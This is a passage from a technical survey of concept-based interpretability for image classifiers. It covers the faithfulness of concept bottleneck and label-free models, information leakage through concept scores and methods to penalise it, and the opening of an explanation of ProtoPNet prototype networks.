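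Tapli and colleagues measured the 25-point drop on the model with this extra training, so the random strings still reached about 60% on a 100-class task, where guessing would give 1%. This is probably because the image-text model assigns a vector even to a meaningless string, and an image's similarities to 2,500 arbitrary vectors contain a lot of information about the image. With the ReLU, developers can at least see whether a sensible concept set beats a nonsensical one, but they still can't tell from accuracy whether the "hooked beak" unit detects hooked beaks.

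Tapli and colleagues also propose a check on the concept set before any training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, turn them into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. The maximum is 4.61. How well the check works depends on the image-text model used. With a model called SAIL, the average entropy on ImageNet100 was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. With CLIP, which is more widely used, relevant concepts and Roman law both came to 4.48. On CUB, also with CLIP, Roman law scored slightly better than the real bird attributes (4.42 against 4.46).

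### Measuring the concept scores themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the concept layer separately from the label predictor. They call a concept layer faithful if it makes the expected error

E[ L( g(x), c ) ]

as small as possible, where x is an image from the actual task, c holds its true concept values and L measures the difference. This is a narrower idea than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it concerns only whether the scores are right and not how the network arrived at them. But even this fails in two common situations.

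Post-hoc models run into trouble when the borrowed dataset looks different from the task. A direction that separates striped from plain fabric may not separate striped from plain birds, even though "striped" means the same thing in both cases. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of transfer between datasets:

error on the task ≤ error on the borrowed dataset + ½D + other terms

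They treat the other terms as constant or negligible. D measures how different the two sets of feature vectors are, and a researcher can estimate it by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's error rate is ε, D is about 2(1 − 2ε). D is 0 when the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 when it never errs. When D is 2, the bound permits any error, so D is more useful for ranking datasets than for guaranteeing a result. It ranked them well in the experiments, with a correlation above 0.9 between estimated D and the concept layer's actual loss of accuracy. Estimating D requires no concept labels for the task.

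Label-free models avoid this mismatch because they train on the task's own images, but the concept labels come from another model and may be wrong. The damage depends on the kind of error. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that for standard ways of training the concept layer, machine-made labels c̃ lead to the same result as true labels c if

E[ (c̃ − c)·z ] = 0

A concept unit detects the concept it is named after if the training labels are correct, or if their errors are uncorrelated with the features. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if CLIP labels an image "boat" whenever it contains water, the "boat" unit learns to detect water.

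The researchers tested both cases on *Elements*, an artificial dataset of geometric objects whose shape, colour and texture are known exactly. The task has 36 classes. They measured each model's label accuracy twice, once with the label predictor the model had learned and once with the correct rule for combining concepts into a label.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, learned predictor | Label accuracy, correct rule |
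|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictors are almost perfect in every row because training adapts them to whatever the concept scores encode. The correct rule depends on each score measuring the concept it is named after, and its accuracy falls to 21% when the labels are borrowed from very different images. Random errors in a quarter of the labels do almost no harm, as the theory predicts.

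The last row also shows that concept accuracy can be misleading. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts in these pictures. An object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a unit that nearly always outputs "absent" is right most of the time but provides almost no information for applying the correct rule. The paper's measure of systematic error, the average correlation between label errors and features, did not reveal the problem either. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), and the paper prefers Grounding DINO as a labelling method on that basis. It would be wrong to expect a figure like 4% on bird photographs, however, because Grounding DINO learned from natural images and *Elements* consists of shapes on a white background.

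### Does the score depend on the right part of the image?

A unit with accurate scores may still use the wrong evidence. For example, the species-level labels in CUB let a network predict the colour of a bird's tail from its head. An explanation that cites the tail would then be false, even though the score is correct.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on CUB with human concept labels and used saliency maps to see which pixels most affected individual concept scores. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs. Independent training, in which the class label has no influence on how the network learns the concepts, did not solve the problem. This is weak evidence on its own, because it consists of a few example images and depends on saliency methods, which Margeloiu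 and colleagues suspect are poorly suited to concept models.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how often a concept's saliency map peaks at the right body part. CUB records the position of each part, so they drew a box 90 pixels wide around the peak and checked whether the right part lay inside. Across eight backbones, it did so only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time for conventional concept bottleneck models, averaged over images and concepts. Label-free models scored 12.0% to 32.3% and post-hoc models 10.7% to 46.4%. In one example, removing a bird's head from the picture lowered the probability of "grey forehead" only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

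Huang and colleagues suspect that the cause is average pooling. An image backbone first produces a grid of vectors, one for each region. Most concept models then average the grid into a single vector, which mixes information from the head, wings and background before the model computes any concept. Their alternative keeps the grid and compares each region with 2,000 learned vectors for object parts. It then predicts the concepts from the best match for each learned vector. This borrows from part-prototype networks, which classify images by such comparisons. With further training penalties, the share of correctly placed peaks rose to between 42.4% and 70.5%, and label accuracy was slightly higher than that of conventional concept models.

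Part of this improvement may come from the measurement method. The older models needed a separate saliency method to locate their concepts, while the new model supplied its own map. One of the penalties also pushes concepts about the same body part towards the same location, which is close to what the score measures. Huang and colleagues also ran a more convincing test that does not use maps. When they blanked out the relevant body part, concept accuracy fell much further with the added penalties than without them, so the penalties made the concept scores depend more on that part.

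Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested existing models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by covering either the body part a concept refers to or an unrelated part. They recorded how much the concept's score changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering the relevant part should change the score much more if the score depends on that part. On CUB, a conventional model's scores changed by 0.113 on average when the relevant part was covered and by 0.107 when an unrelated part was. The changes were 0.053 and 0.052 for a label-free model, and 0.035 and 0.034 for a concept embedding model. For example, the predicted tail colour stayed the same when the tail was covered.

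A black patch makes a photograph unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be hard to interpret, but Raman and colleagues got similar results with patches in the average colour. Random disturbance from the patches also would not explain why the results were better on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Its concepts are whole objects, such as bowls and spoons, and the changes were 0.144 for relevant objects and 0.095 for unrelated ones. One plausible explanation is that the objects in a scene vary more independently than the parts of a bird. Raman and colleagues prove that when concepts are strongly correlated, a network can predict one accurately from the others alone. They also found that scores became more consistent when the training set contained more combinations of concepts.

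The problem can also occur without correlation. Raman and colleagues built images containing triangles and squares at fixed positions, where the shape in one position was independent of the shape in another. Small networks learned every concept perfectly, but in the deepest ones the researchers could change a concept's score by more than 0.9 by altering only pixels outside its position. They searched for the most disruptive alterations, which are unlikely to occur by accident. Blanking out another shape changed the score by only 0.052, compared with 0.500 for the relevant shape. A network can therefore pass a test with ordinary changes and fail one with deliberately chosen changes. Which test matters depends on whether anyone might want to manipulate the explanation.

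Later work makes similar repairs to label-free models. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) asks GPT-4o for concepts that combine a part with an attribute, such as "black beak", and adds training objectives intended to tie each concept to the region it describes. However, a unit that responds to the correct region can still detect the wrong attribute, such as the beak's colour when the unit is named for the beak's shape.

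### Attaching pictures to the names

A more direct approach is to show people what the model counts as an example of each concept. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, make a collection of image parts the only route from the input to the concepts. Their model works as follows:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and the nose in a portrait, and blacks out everything else around each one.
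2. An encoder turns each part into a vector and compares it with the vectors of the stored prototypes. The similarities become weights that add up to 1.
3. Every prototype has a fixed probability for each concept. The model averages these probabilities using the weights, and rounds the result to yes or no.
4. The label predictor computes the label from the yes-or-no concepts.

Suppose a patch of hair gets a weight of 0.9 on a prototype whose probability for "grey hair" is 0.95, and a weight of 0.1 on one whose probability is 0.05. The patch's probability for grey hair is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the concept is present.

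Halfway through training, the model replaces each learned prototype with the most similar part of a real training image. It computes the prototype's vector from that picture, so the vector can't contain information that the picture lacks. All the prototypes can then be listed in a table, where each row shows a picture and its concepts. One row for CelebA portraits shows a piece of hair with the concepts "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". The table also defines each concept by its pictures, so something counts as brown hair if it looks like any of the pictures listed with that concept.

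Because the table is part of the model, a person can correct it. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on pairs of coloured digits after changing 30% of the 3s to the label 1 and 30% of the 4s to the label 8, so some prototypes showed one digit but had the name of another. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test data from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their names raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the same mistakes would be spread across the network's weights, and there would be no entry to correct.

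The model was nearly as accurate as a conventional concept bottleneck. On digits with clean labels, the two matched. On CelebA, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, against 81.3% for the conventional model, and its label accuracy was 83.0%, against 84.0%. Although these tasks are fairly simple, the model needed 120 prototypes for CelebA, and somebody would have to inspect each one.

The table lets people verify that the stored pictures match their concept names. The masking also guarantees that once the image is in parts, the pixels outside a part have no effect on that part's concepts, which is a much stronger assurance than a saliency map gives. (The segmentation network does process the whole image to decide where each part ends, so the outline itself could carry some information from elsewhere.)

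But the table doesn't show what makes a new image part similar to a prototype. A deep encoder computes that similarity, and a patch of wavy blond hair might match because of its colour, its waves or its outline. A prototype passes on all its concepts together, so even one with a correct picture and correct names could assign "wavy" to straight hair of the same colour. The digit experiment avoids this problem because each prototype shows a recognisable digit with only one correct name. Colamonaco and colleagues report no study in which people used the tables to find errors they didn't already know about. The label predictor in their experiments was also a small neural network, so the explanation covers the step from pixels to concepts better than the step from concepts to the label.

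### When discovered concepts misstate the model

Many post-hoc methods work from the bottom up. They look for concepts in a trained network without using any labels, then describe the network's output as the combined effect of those concepts. This description may also be wrong, because the methods don't change the network. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja measure how wrong such descriptions are.

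They argue that earlier measures gave these methods too much credit. Some delete a concept and see whether the output changes, but nobody knows how to remove one concept without disturbing others, and the altered data may be so unusual that the network's response means little. Other measures try to reproduce the output from the concepts with a complicated model that no reader of the explanation could imitate. Kumar and Ahuja's measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, uses only the arithmetic that the explanation itself suggests. For each class i, it multiplies every concept's score by its stated importance and adds the results:

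ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁·sᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂·sᵢ₂ + … + αᵢₖ·sᵢₖ

sᵢₖ is the score of concept k for class i, and αᵢₖ is its importance. SURF then compares these totals with the network's real scores for all classes. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. The result is 0 if the explanation reproduces the network's probabilities and 1 if the two sets of probabilities do not overlap.

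Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure, SURF, on explanations whose quality they knew. The network's own final weights make a perfect explanation, and SURF gave it an error of 0. The error rose to 0.862 with random importances, and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An older measure still gave a perfect result with random importances, because it never used them. Another rated the completely random explanation far higher than the perfect one, with 97.6% agreement against 9.0%.

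They then tested seven explanation methods on a network that classifies photographs of objects, allowing five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds feature vectors from a small number of active units, did best, with an error of 0.195. Four methods had errors between 0.628 and 0.932. One of these, ICE, named the same top class as the network for 98.9% of images and still had an error of 0.628, so agreement on the top class can hide large differences elsewhere. Kumar and Ahuja think a major cause of the errors is that most of the methods derive each class's concepts only from images of that class, and the concepts then work badly on other images. Adding concepts did not reliably help, as four methods improved only slightly or got worse on at least one measure.

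SURF applies only to a network's final layer, and it excludes concept bottleneck models on the grounds that their explanation is already part of the model. That is reasonable for the step from concepts to label when the label predictor is linear. But a linear bottleneck built on random strings would also get a perfect SURF score, because the weighted sum is exactly how it computes its output. SURF measures whether a set of concepts accounts for the network's output, so a separate check is needed to establish whether "hooked beak" is the right name for one of them.

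## What happens when concept scores carry hidden information?

A concept unit can accurately detect the property it is named after and still mislead, because the label predictor receives the unit's exact score rather than a yes or no. A "hooked beak" unit might score above 0.5 for every hooked beak and below 0.5 for every straight one, while its exact score also varies with the species. Someone reading the explanation would see a high score for "hooked beak" and could not tell that the score also identifies the species.

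This is leakage, and information theory gives a way to measure it. Let y be the label, c the true concept values and ĉ the scores the network computes. Then

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the average uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. H(y | ĉ, c) is the average uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. Leakage is the first minus the second, so it is zero if the scores provide no information about the label beyond what the true concepts provide.

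Suppose a model has to tell parrots from falcons, the two are equally common, and the only concept is "hooked beak". Both kinds of bird have one. The network gives every parrot a score of 0.7 and every falcon a score of 0.9. Anyone who tests the concept by rounding the scores at 0.5 will find it correct for every photograph. The true concept is always "present", so it leaves the full uncertainty about the label:

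H(y | c) = −½·log₂½ − ½·log₂½ = 1

The score identifies the bird, so H(y | ĉ, c) = 0 and the leakage is one bit, which is all the information this task requires.

A label predictor that outputs "falcon" for scores above 0.8 will always be right. Its explanation for a falcon is "hooked beak, 0.9", although a hooked beak can't distinguish a falcon from a parrot. If a person confirms the beak by setting the score to 1 for every bird, the model labels them all falcons and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect on knee X-rays, where inserting the true concept values made a weakly supervised model slightly worse.

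### Rounding the scores

Hard concepts remove the leak in this example. Both birds get a 1, so ĉ equals c and the label predictor can only guess, which is the best possible from that concept.

Rounding concept scores to yes or no makes leakage harder but doesn't rule it out, because a hard concept can still leak information through its errors. If the network marked every parrot's beak "absent", the yes-or-no value would again reveal the species, but concept accuracy would fall to 50% and a developer would notice. Small errors spread across many concepts are harder to notice. A hard concept that is wrong 3% of the time can leak at most about 0.19 bits, but 100 such concepts could leak up to 19 bits in total, and telling 200 equally common species apart takes only 7.6 bits.

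Researchers began to study the problem in 2021. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores can let a label predictor exploit information about other concepts or about the label itself. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez replied in 2022 with models that pass on only hard concepts. Rounding has a cost, because it also discards legitimate information about how certain the network is. To recover some of the lost accuracy, they predicted the concepts one after another, each with the help of the ones before it:

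p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) · …

An autoregressive model predicts concepts one at a time and uses earlier predictions to make later ones. A bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too, so a network that has already predicted the crown can use that prediction when the throat is unclear. The label predictor still receives only yes or no for each concept.

The autoregressive model's gain in accuracy depends heavily on the experiment. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report 76.1% on CUB for the autoregressive model, compared with 65.0% for a jointly trained hard bottleneck and 70.8% for a soft one. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, lists 69.2%, 67.3% and 67.5% for the same three kinds of model. Park also notes that when a person corrects a concept, the autoregressive model can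 easily update only the concepts that come later in its fixed order, and updating the earlier ones requires repeated random sampling.

Park's alternative drops the order. From the image, the network estimates the probability of each of K latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts that it has learned without using the labels. Within a latent class, it treats the concepts as independent. Suppose a portrait is equally likely to belong to a "dressed-up" class, where earrings and a necklace each have a probability of 0.75, or to a "casual" class, where each has a probability of 0.25. The necklace starts with a probability of 0.5. Once a person confirms the earrings, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the dressed-up class to 0.75, and the necklace's probability becomes

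0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

With this method, a hard model reached 72.4% accuracy on CUB, compared with 67.5% for the soft bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, where the image network was small, it reached 40.0%, compared with 39.3% for the soft bottleneck and 38.0% for an ordinary hard one. These results suggest that much of the accuracy lost through rounding comes from ignoring how concepts depend on one another, so a developer may be able to recover it without leakage.

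### Measuring one concept at a time

The formula for leakage considers all the concepts together, which can hide a problem. Leakage can't exceed H(y | c), so it is zero whenever the true concepts determine the label. But a network can distort its scores even when its concepts are complete. Take the label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is present, which no weighted sum of the true values can compute. A network could get around this with the following scores:

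| Concepts present | First score | Second score | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| First only | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | yes |
| Second only | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | no |

Every score is correct when rounded at 0.5, and a linear label predictor now gets every label right by predicting "yes" when the sum of the scores exceeds 1.3. But a score of 0.4 now means that this concept is absent and the other is present, rather than that this concept is probably absent. If both concepts are present and a person sets both scores to 1, the sum becomes 2 and the model wrongly predicts "yes".

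To detect this, a researcher has to examine each score separately. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures that do so. The concepts-task leakage score concerns how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. The interconcept leakage score concerns how much more it reveals about the other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the two kinds of leakage as

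I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y) and I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

If the four rows of the table are equally common, the true value of the first concept gives no information about the label or the second concept. The score for that first concept determines both, so each gap is one bit.

The comparison with the label can underestimate leakage when the network predicts a concept badly. The chain rule of information theory gives

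I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ)

The last term is the useful information about the label that the concept score has lost. If a score leaks half a bit and loses half a bit, the difference is zero. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which applies both measures to models that diagnose a severe lung condition, therefore treats a negative difference as a sign of poor concept learning. It also ranks one model as leaking more than another if one of its two leakage scores is higher and the other is comparable. This rule gives no ranking when one leakage score is higher and the other is lower.

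Parisini and colleagues found that their scores strongly predict how a model behaves under intervention, and do so better than earlier measures. The scores are therefore useful for choosing between models before anyone has tried to correct one. They also examined concept embedding models, whose concept vectors can by design carry extra information about the label, and found that these vectors carry information about other concepts as well.

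Incomplete concepts encourage leakage because the network can predict the label better by passing on what the concepts leave out. The table shows that a label predictor too simple for the task can have the same effect. Weak concept supervision penalizes distorted scores only lightly, and representing a concept with a vector leaves more room for extra information. Joint training also encourages leakage, whereas an independently trained label predictor can't learn to use what the scores leak. Espinosa Zarlenga found that independently trained models lost more accuracy than others as the number of bird concepts fell, which suggests that the other models were using leaked information to compensate.

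### Penalising the extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which encourages accurate concept predictions but hardly restricts what else the scores encode. Suppose the raw score for "hooked beak", before the model converts it to a probability, is 5 for parrots and 8 for falcons. The probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9997, and the usual penalty for concept errors is below 0.01 for both. Training therefore does almost nothing to remove a difference that distinguishes parrots from falcons.

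Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty on

I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ)

This is the information that score j carries about the image x when the true value of concept j is already known. If it is zero, the image affects the score only through the concept. The method is an information bottleneck, which trains a network to keep the information it needs about one thing and discard the rest.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a large network, so Almudévar and colleagues use an approximation. For a yes-or-no concept, they set a target of 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and the penalty for each score is

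½·(score − target)²

The penalty is now 2 for the parrot's score of 5 and 12.5 for the falcon's score of 8, so training moves both scores towards 3. The model also adds random noise to every score, which makes small remaining differences harder to use. A constant γ sets the penalty's weight.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some properties of the images from the concept list. They then trained one classifier to predict a withheld property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores together. The second classifier's improvement over the first, as a share of the total uncertainty about the property, measures how much hidden information the scores contain. One dataset, MPI3D, consists of pictures of a robot arm holding an object. The models had to identify the object's shape from concepts only weakly related to it.

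| Model | MPI3D, hidden information | MPI3D, label accuracy | CIFAR-10, hidden information | CIFAR-10, label accuracy | CUB, hidden information | CUB, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 43.2% | 100% | 27.2% | 73.1% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
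| Autoregressive | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 68.9% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The MPI3D results are the clearest evidence of how far leakage can go. An ordinary concept bottleneck identified the shape 99.9% of the time, although its concepts contain little information about shape. When the penalty removed the hidden information, accuracy fell to 24.9%. The autoregressive model scored about the same because rounding kept the hidden information from its label predictor. (Almudévar and colleagues measured hidden information before rounding, so the 28.2% describes what the network computed and not what the label predictor received.)

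The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even a high γ reduced hidden information only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and it lowered accuracy by more than three points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing hidden information completely is still difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy changed little, staying at 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB.

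Networks also retain information that doesn't help predict the label. In Shapes3D, a dataset of rendered objects in a room, one withheld property, orientation, is unrelated to the label. An ordinary concept bottleneck's scores still removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, while the minimal models' scores removed none, even with a low γ. Completing the concept list would therefore not be enough to keep hidden information out of the scores.

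Removing hidden information generally made concept corrections more effective. On some datasets, correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model increased its error, while minimal models with a low or medium γ improved the most. On animal photographs, where every model had little hidden information, all models responded to corrections about equally well. These results are what we would expect if leakage makes corrections less effective.

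In practice, developers can't measure how much the scores reveal about unannotated properties. Almudévar and colleagues found that the oracle information score can be used instead. It checks whether the predicted concepts are more closely related to one another than the true concepts are. Its rank correlation with hidden information was between 0.66 and 0.90 across the five datasets. Developers can use it to choose γ because it requires only the concept scores and annotations.

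Galliamov and colleagues penalise a different quantity. With z for the network's latent vector, their training objective is to make

I(z; ĉ) + I(ĉ; y) − β·I(x; ĉ)

as large as possible. The last term counts all the information that the scores carry about the image, including the legitimate part about the concepts. This should remove irrelevant detail, but it is a doubtful remedy for leakage about the label. In the parrot example, leaking the species raises all three quantities by one bit, because the network computes the scores from z. The objective gains 2 and loses β, so as long as β is below 2 it favours the leak. Only the requirement that scores match their annotations works against it. The penalty used by Almudévar and colleagues doesn't have this problem because it exempts only information about the concept itself.

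Galliamov and colleagues report substantially less leakage and better responses to correction. Their method also increased label accuracy for every type of model they tried on CUB, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% for a jointly trained soft bottleneck. Results on animal photographs were mixed, and the autoregressive model's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.6% with one version of the penalty and to 87.9% with the other. But higher label accuracy can't show that a remedy for leakage works, since leaking more label information would also raise it.

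### Shuffling the concept labels

A simpler test for leakage doesn't require estimating information. Park shuffles the concept annotations among the training images, so that each image gets the complete list of concepts from another image. Each concept, such as a hooked beak, is as common as before and still occurs with the same other concepts, but the annotations no longer describe the images. Park then retrains the model with the correct class labels. If the model can predict the label only through the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy on new images should fall to chance.

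On CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1% accuracy, Park's model and an ordinary hard bottleneck both fell to 1.0%. A model that links its concepts through a Gaussian distribution reached 5.0%. A label-free concept bottleneck trained on shuffled CLIP similarities reached 65.3%. The same kind of model reached 64.8% with the correct similarities, so linking the concepts to the right images did not improve its accuracy.

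The label-free result agrees with the earlier finding that random concepts can preserve almost all the information in a network's features. When the annotations are random, the concept layer can learn little except each concept's average, so its scores barely vary between images. But the label-free method rescales every score to a standard spread before passing it to the label predictor. This probably magnifies tiny differences between images enough for the predictor to use them, whereas rounding removes them.

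The test shows what a model can do when its concepts are meaningless, not how much it leaks after normal training. A label-free model with well-grounded concepts might rely on their meaning and still fail the test. A hard model that passes might still leak through its errors when trained on real annotations. The test is better at identifying designs whose accuracy provides no evidence about their concepts.

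Park's results with corrections are more direct evidence about normal training. On CIFAR-10, revealing the true values of 50 concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% but raised the hard bottleneck's from 86.8% to 89.3%. Part of the difference may come from how Park made the corrections. Label-free scores have no fixed value for "present", so Park replaced each one with the average score of training images that had the same concept label. This removes legitimate differences of degree along with any leaked information. The "true" values also came from CLIP, not from people. Even so, a nine-point drop after correction suggests that the label-free model does not rely mainly on what its concepts mean.

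### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage lacks information required for accurate predictions, and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives. The aim should be to control leakage so that it does no damage.

This requires dividing each concept's representation into two parts. One part, c̄ᵢ, encodes the concept and is the part that an intervention changes. The other, rᵢ, is a residual that carries everything else. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is

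I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

The right side measures how incomplete the concepts are, and the residuals together must supply all the missing information. The other condition, localisation, is

I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

Here ĉ₋ᵢ and c₋ᵢ stand for all the concepts except i. Given everything else in the model, the part that a person can change must add as much information about the label as the true concept would.

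By this definition, the leak in the parrot example is harmful. The beak score is a single number, so correcting it also overwrites the information about the species. The leak would be benign if the model gave every hooked beak a score of 1 and encoded the species in a separate number. A person could then correct the beak score without losing the species information.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the penalty mentioned earlier for hybrid models, which is the label error after inserting all the true concepts. A short argument shows why this promotes sufficiency. If the label predictor is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach, measured as cross-entropy, is the uncertainty that remains once it has the true concepts and the residuals:

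H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

Because H(y | c) depends only on the data, the network can reduce the error only by increasing I(y; r | c), the information about y that the residuals r provide beyond c.

The proof assumes localisation, so it can't show that training produces it. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it tends to develop anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the true concept value inserted during training is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. In one experiment, the researcher gave an ordinary network no objective for predicting concepts, but replaced the outputs of 22 neurons with the true values of 22 bird concepts during training. Correcting those neurons later improved the network's predictions. The neurons had also learned to detect their concepts to some extent. Given one image with a concept and one without, a neuron scored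 the image with the concept higher about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A bottleneck with normal concept supervision reached 94%.

The evidence on corrections supports Espinosa Zarlenga. Concept embedding models leak a lot, but when training randomly inserts true concept values, they respond to corrections at least as well as an independently trained bottleneck. Park trained a concept embedding model without that step, and its accuracy on CUB, averaged over the whole course of corrections, was 87.5%, compared with 96.0% for a hard bottleneck. Leakage can therefore make corrections less useful, but suitable training can prevent this. Label-free models responded badly to corrections, losing accuracy as Park made them. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the case for benign leakage is strongest for these models, but by this measure their current leakage isn't benign.

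The argument is weaker for explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga contends that researchers who call leaky models less interpretable rarely define interpretability, so their claim can't be tested. By the usual measures, such as concept accuracy and the comparison of largest weights described earlier, a leaky hybrid model looked as interpretable as a strict bottleneck. But these measures can't detect the problem. In the parrot example, concept accuracy is perfect and the only weight is on "hooked beak", even though the concept's meaning contributes nothing to the decision. Researchers can also test the claim by measuring how much of a model's prediction the displayed concepts account for, as Debot and Marra do for side channels.

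Benign leakage doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. In the repaired parrot model, the separate number supplies the one bit the concept lacks, and the beak score, like the true concept, contributes nothing. Both conditions hold exactly. The model is always right and corrections do no harm, but the named concept explains none of the difference between a parrot and a falcon.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that incomplete concepts prevent any model from fully explaining its predictions, whether or not it leaks. This confuses the model's prediction with the correct answer. A hard bottleneck with a linear label predictor and incomplete concepts will often be wrong, but its concept values still account for everything the label predictor did, so users can trace the cause of a mistake, at least from the concepts onwards. With a leaky model, the cause may be information in the concept scores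 that no named concept describes.

Hidden information is also a safety concern. A label predictor may use leaked information about something that happens to accompany the label, such as the background of a photograph, and then fail when conditions change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern as legitimate but regards it as a problem of neural networks in general. The cause is general, but one reason to build a concept model is to let people notice when a prediction relies on the wrong thing, and they can't notice this if the information is hidden in a score for "hooked beak".

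The two sides disagree less about design than their titles suggest. As a next step, Almudévar and colleagues propose adding an extra unit for information that the label needs and the concepts lack, while keeping the penalty on the named scores. The resulting hybrid model would have clean concepts and could meet both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. Its explanation for a falcon would list "hooked beak" with the same score that a parrot gets, next to an unnamed unit that distinguished the two birds. A reader would at least know that the model did not use the beak to tell them apart.

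## How does a prototype network classify by resemblance?

A prototype network explains a prediction by showing part of the new photograph next to part of a training photograph, with a number for how similar they are. A concept bottleneck model instead gives a score for a named concept, such as "hooked beak". Training a prototype network requires only class labels, so nobody has to choose a list of concepts or annotate images with them. But because the explanation doesn't name any concepts, the reader has to work out what the two parts have in common.

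Most later designs build on ProtoPNet, the prototypical part network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. An earlier network compared whole images with prototypes and used a decoder to turn each prototype into a picture, but the decoder couldn't produce realistic pictures of natural scenes. ProtoPNet compares parts of images and takes each prototype from a real photograph, so it doesn't need a decoder.

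### From image patches to a class score

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. The network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. Each of these 49 vectors, called a latent patch, contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers and corresponds roughly to one square of the photograph.

A prototype p is a vector of the same length. The network computes the squared distance from every latent patch z to every prototype,

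d² = ‖z − p‖²

and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The constant ε keeps the result finite when the two vectors are identical. An exact match scores 9.21 when ε = 0.0001, and the similarity approaches 0 as the distance grows. Each prototype has 49 similarities, one per patch, and the network keeps only the highest. A bird's head can therefore match a head prototype wherever the head appears in the picture.

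These steps make up g, which turns the image into a list of readable scores. The label predictor f is linear. For each class, it multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight and adds up the results. For CUB, Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, or 2,000 in total. During the first stage of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

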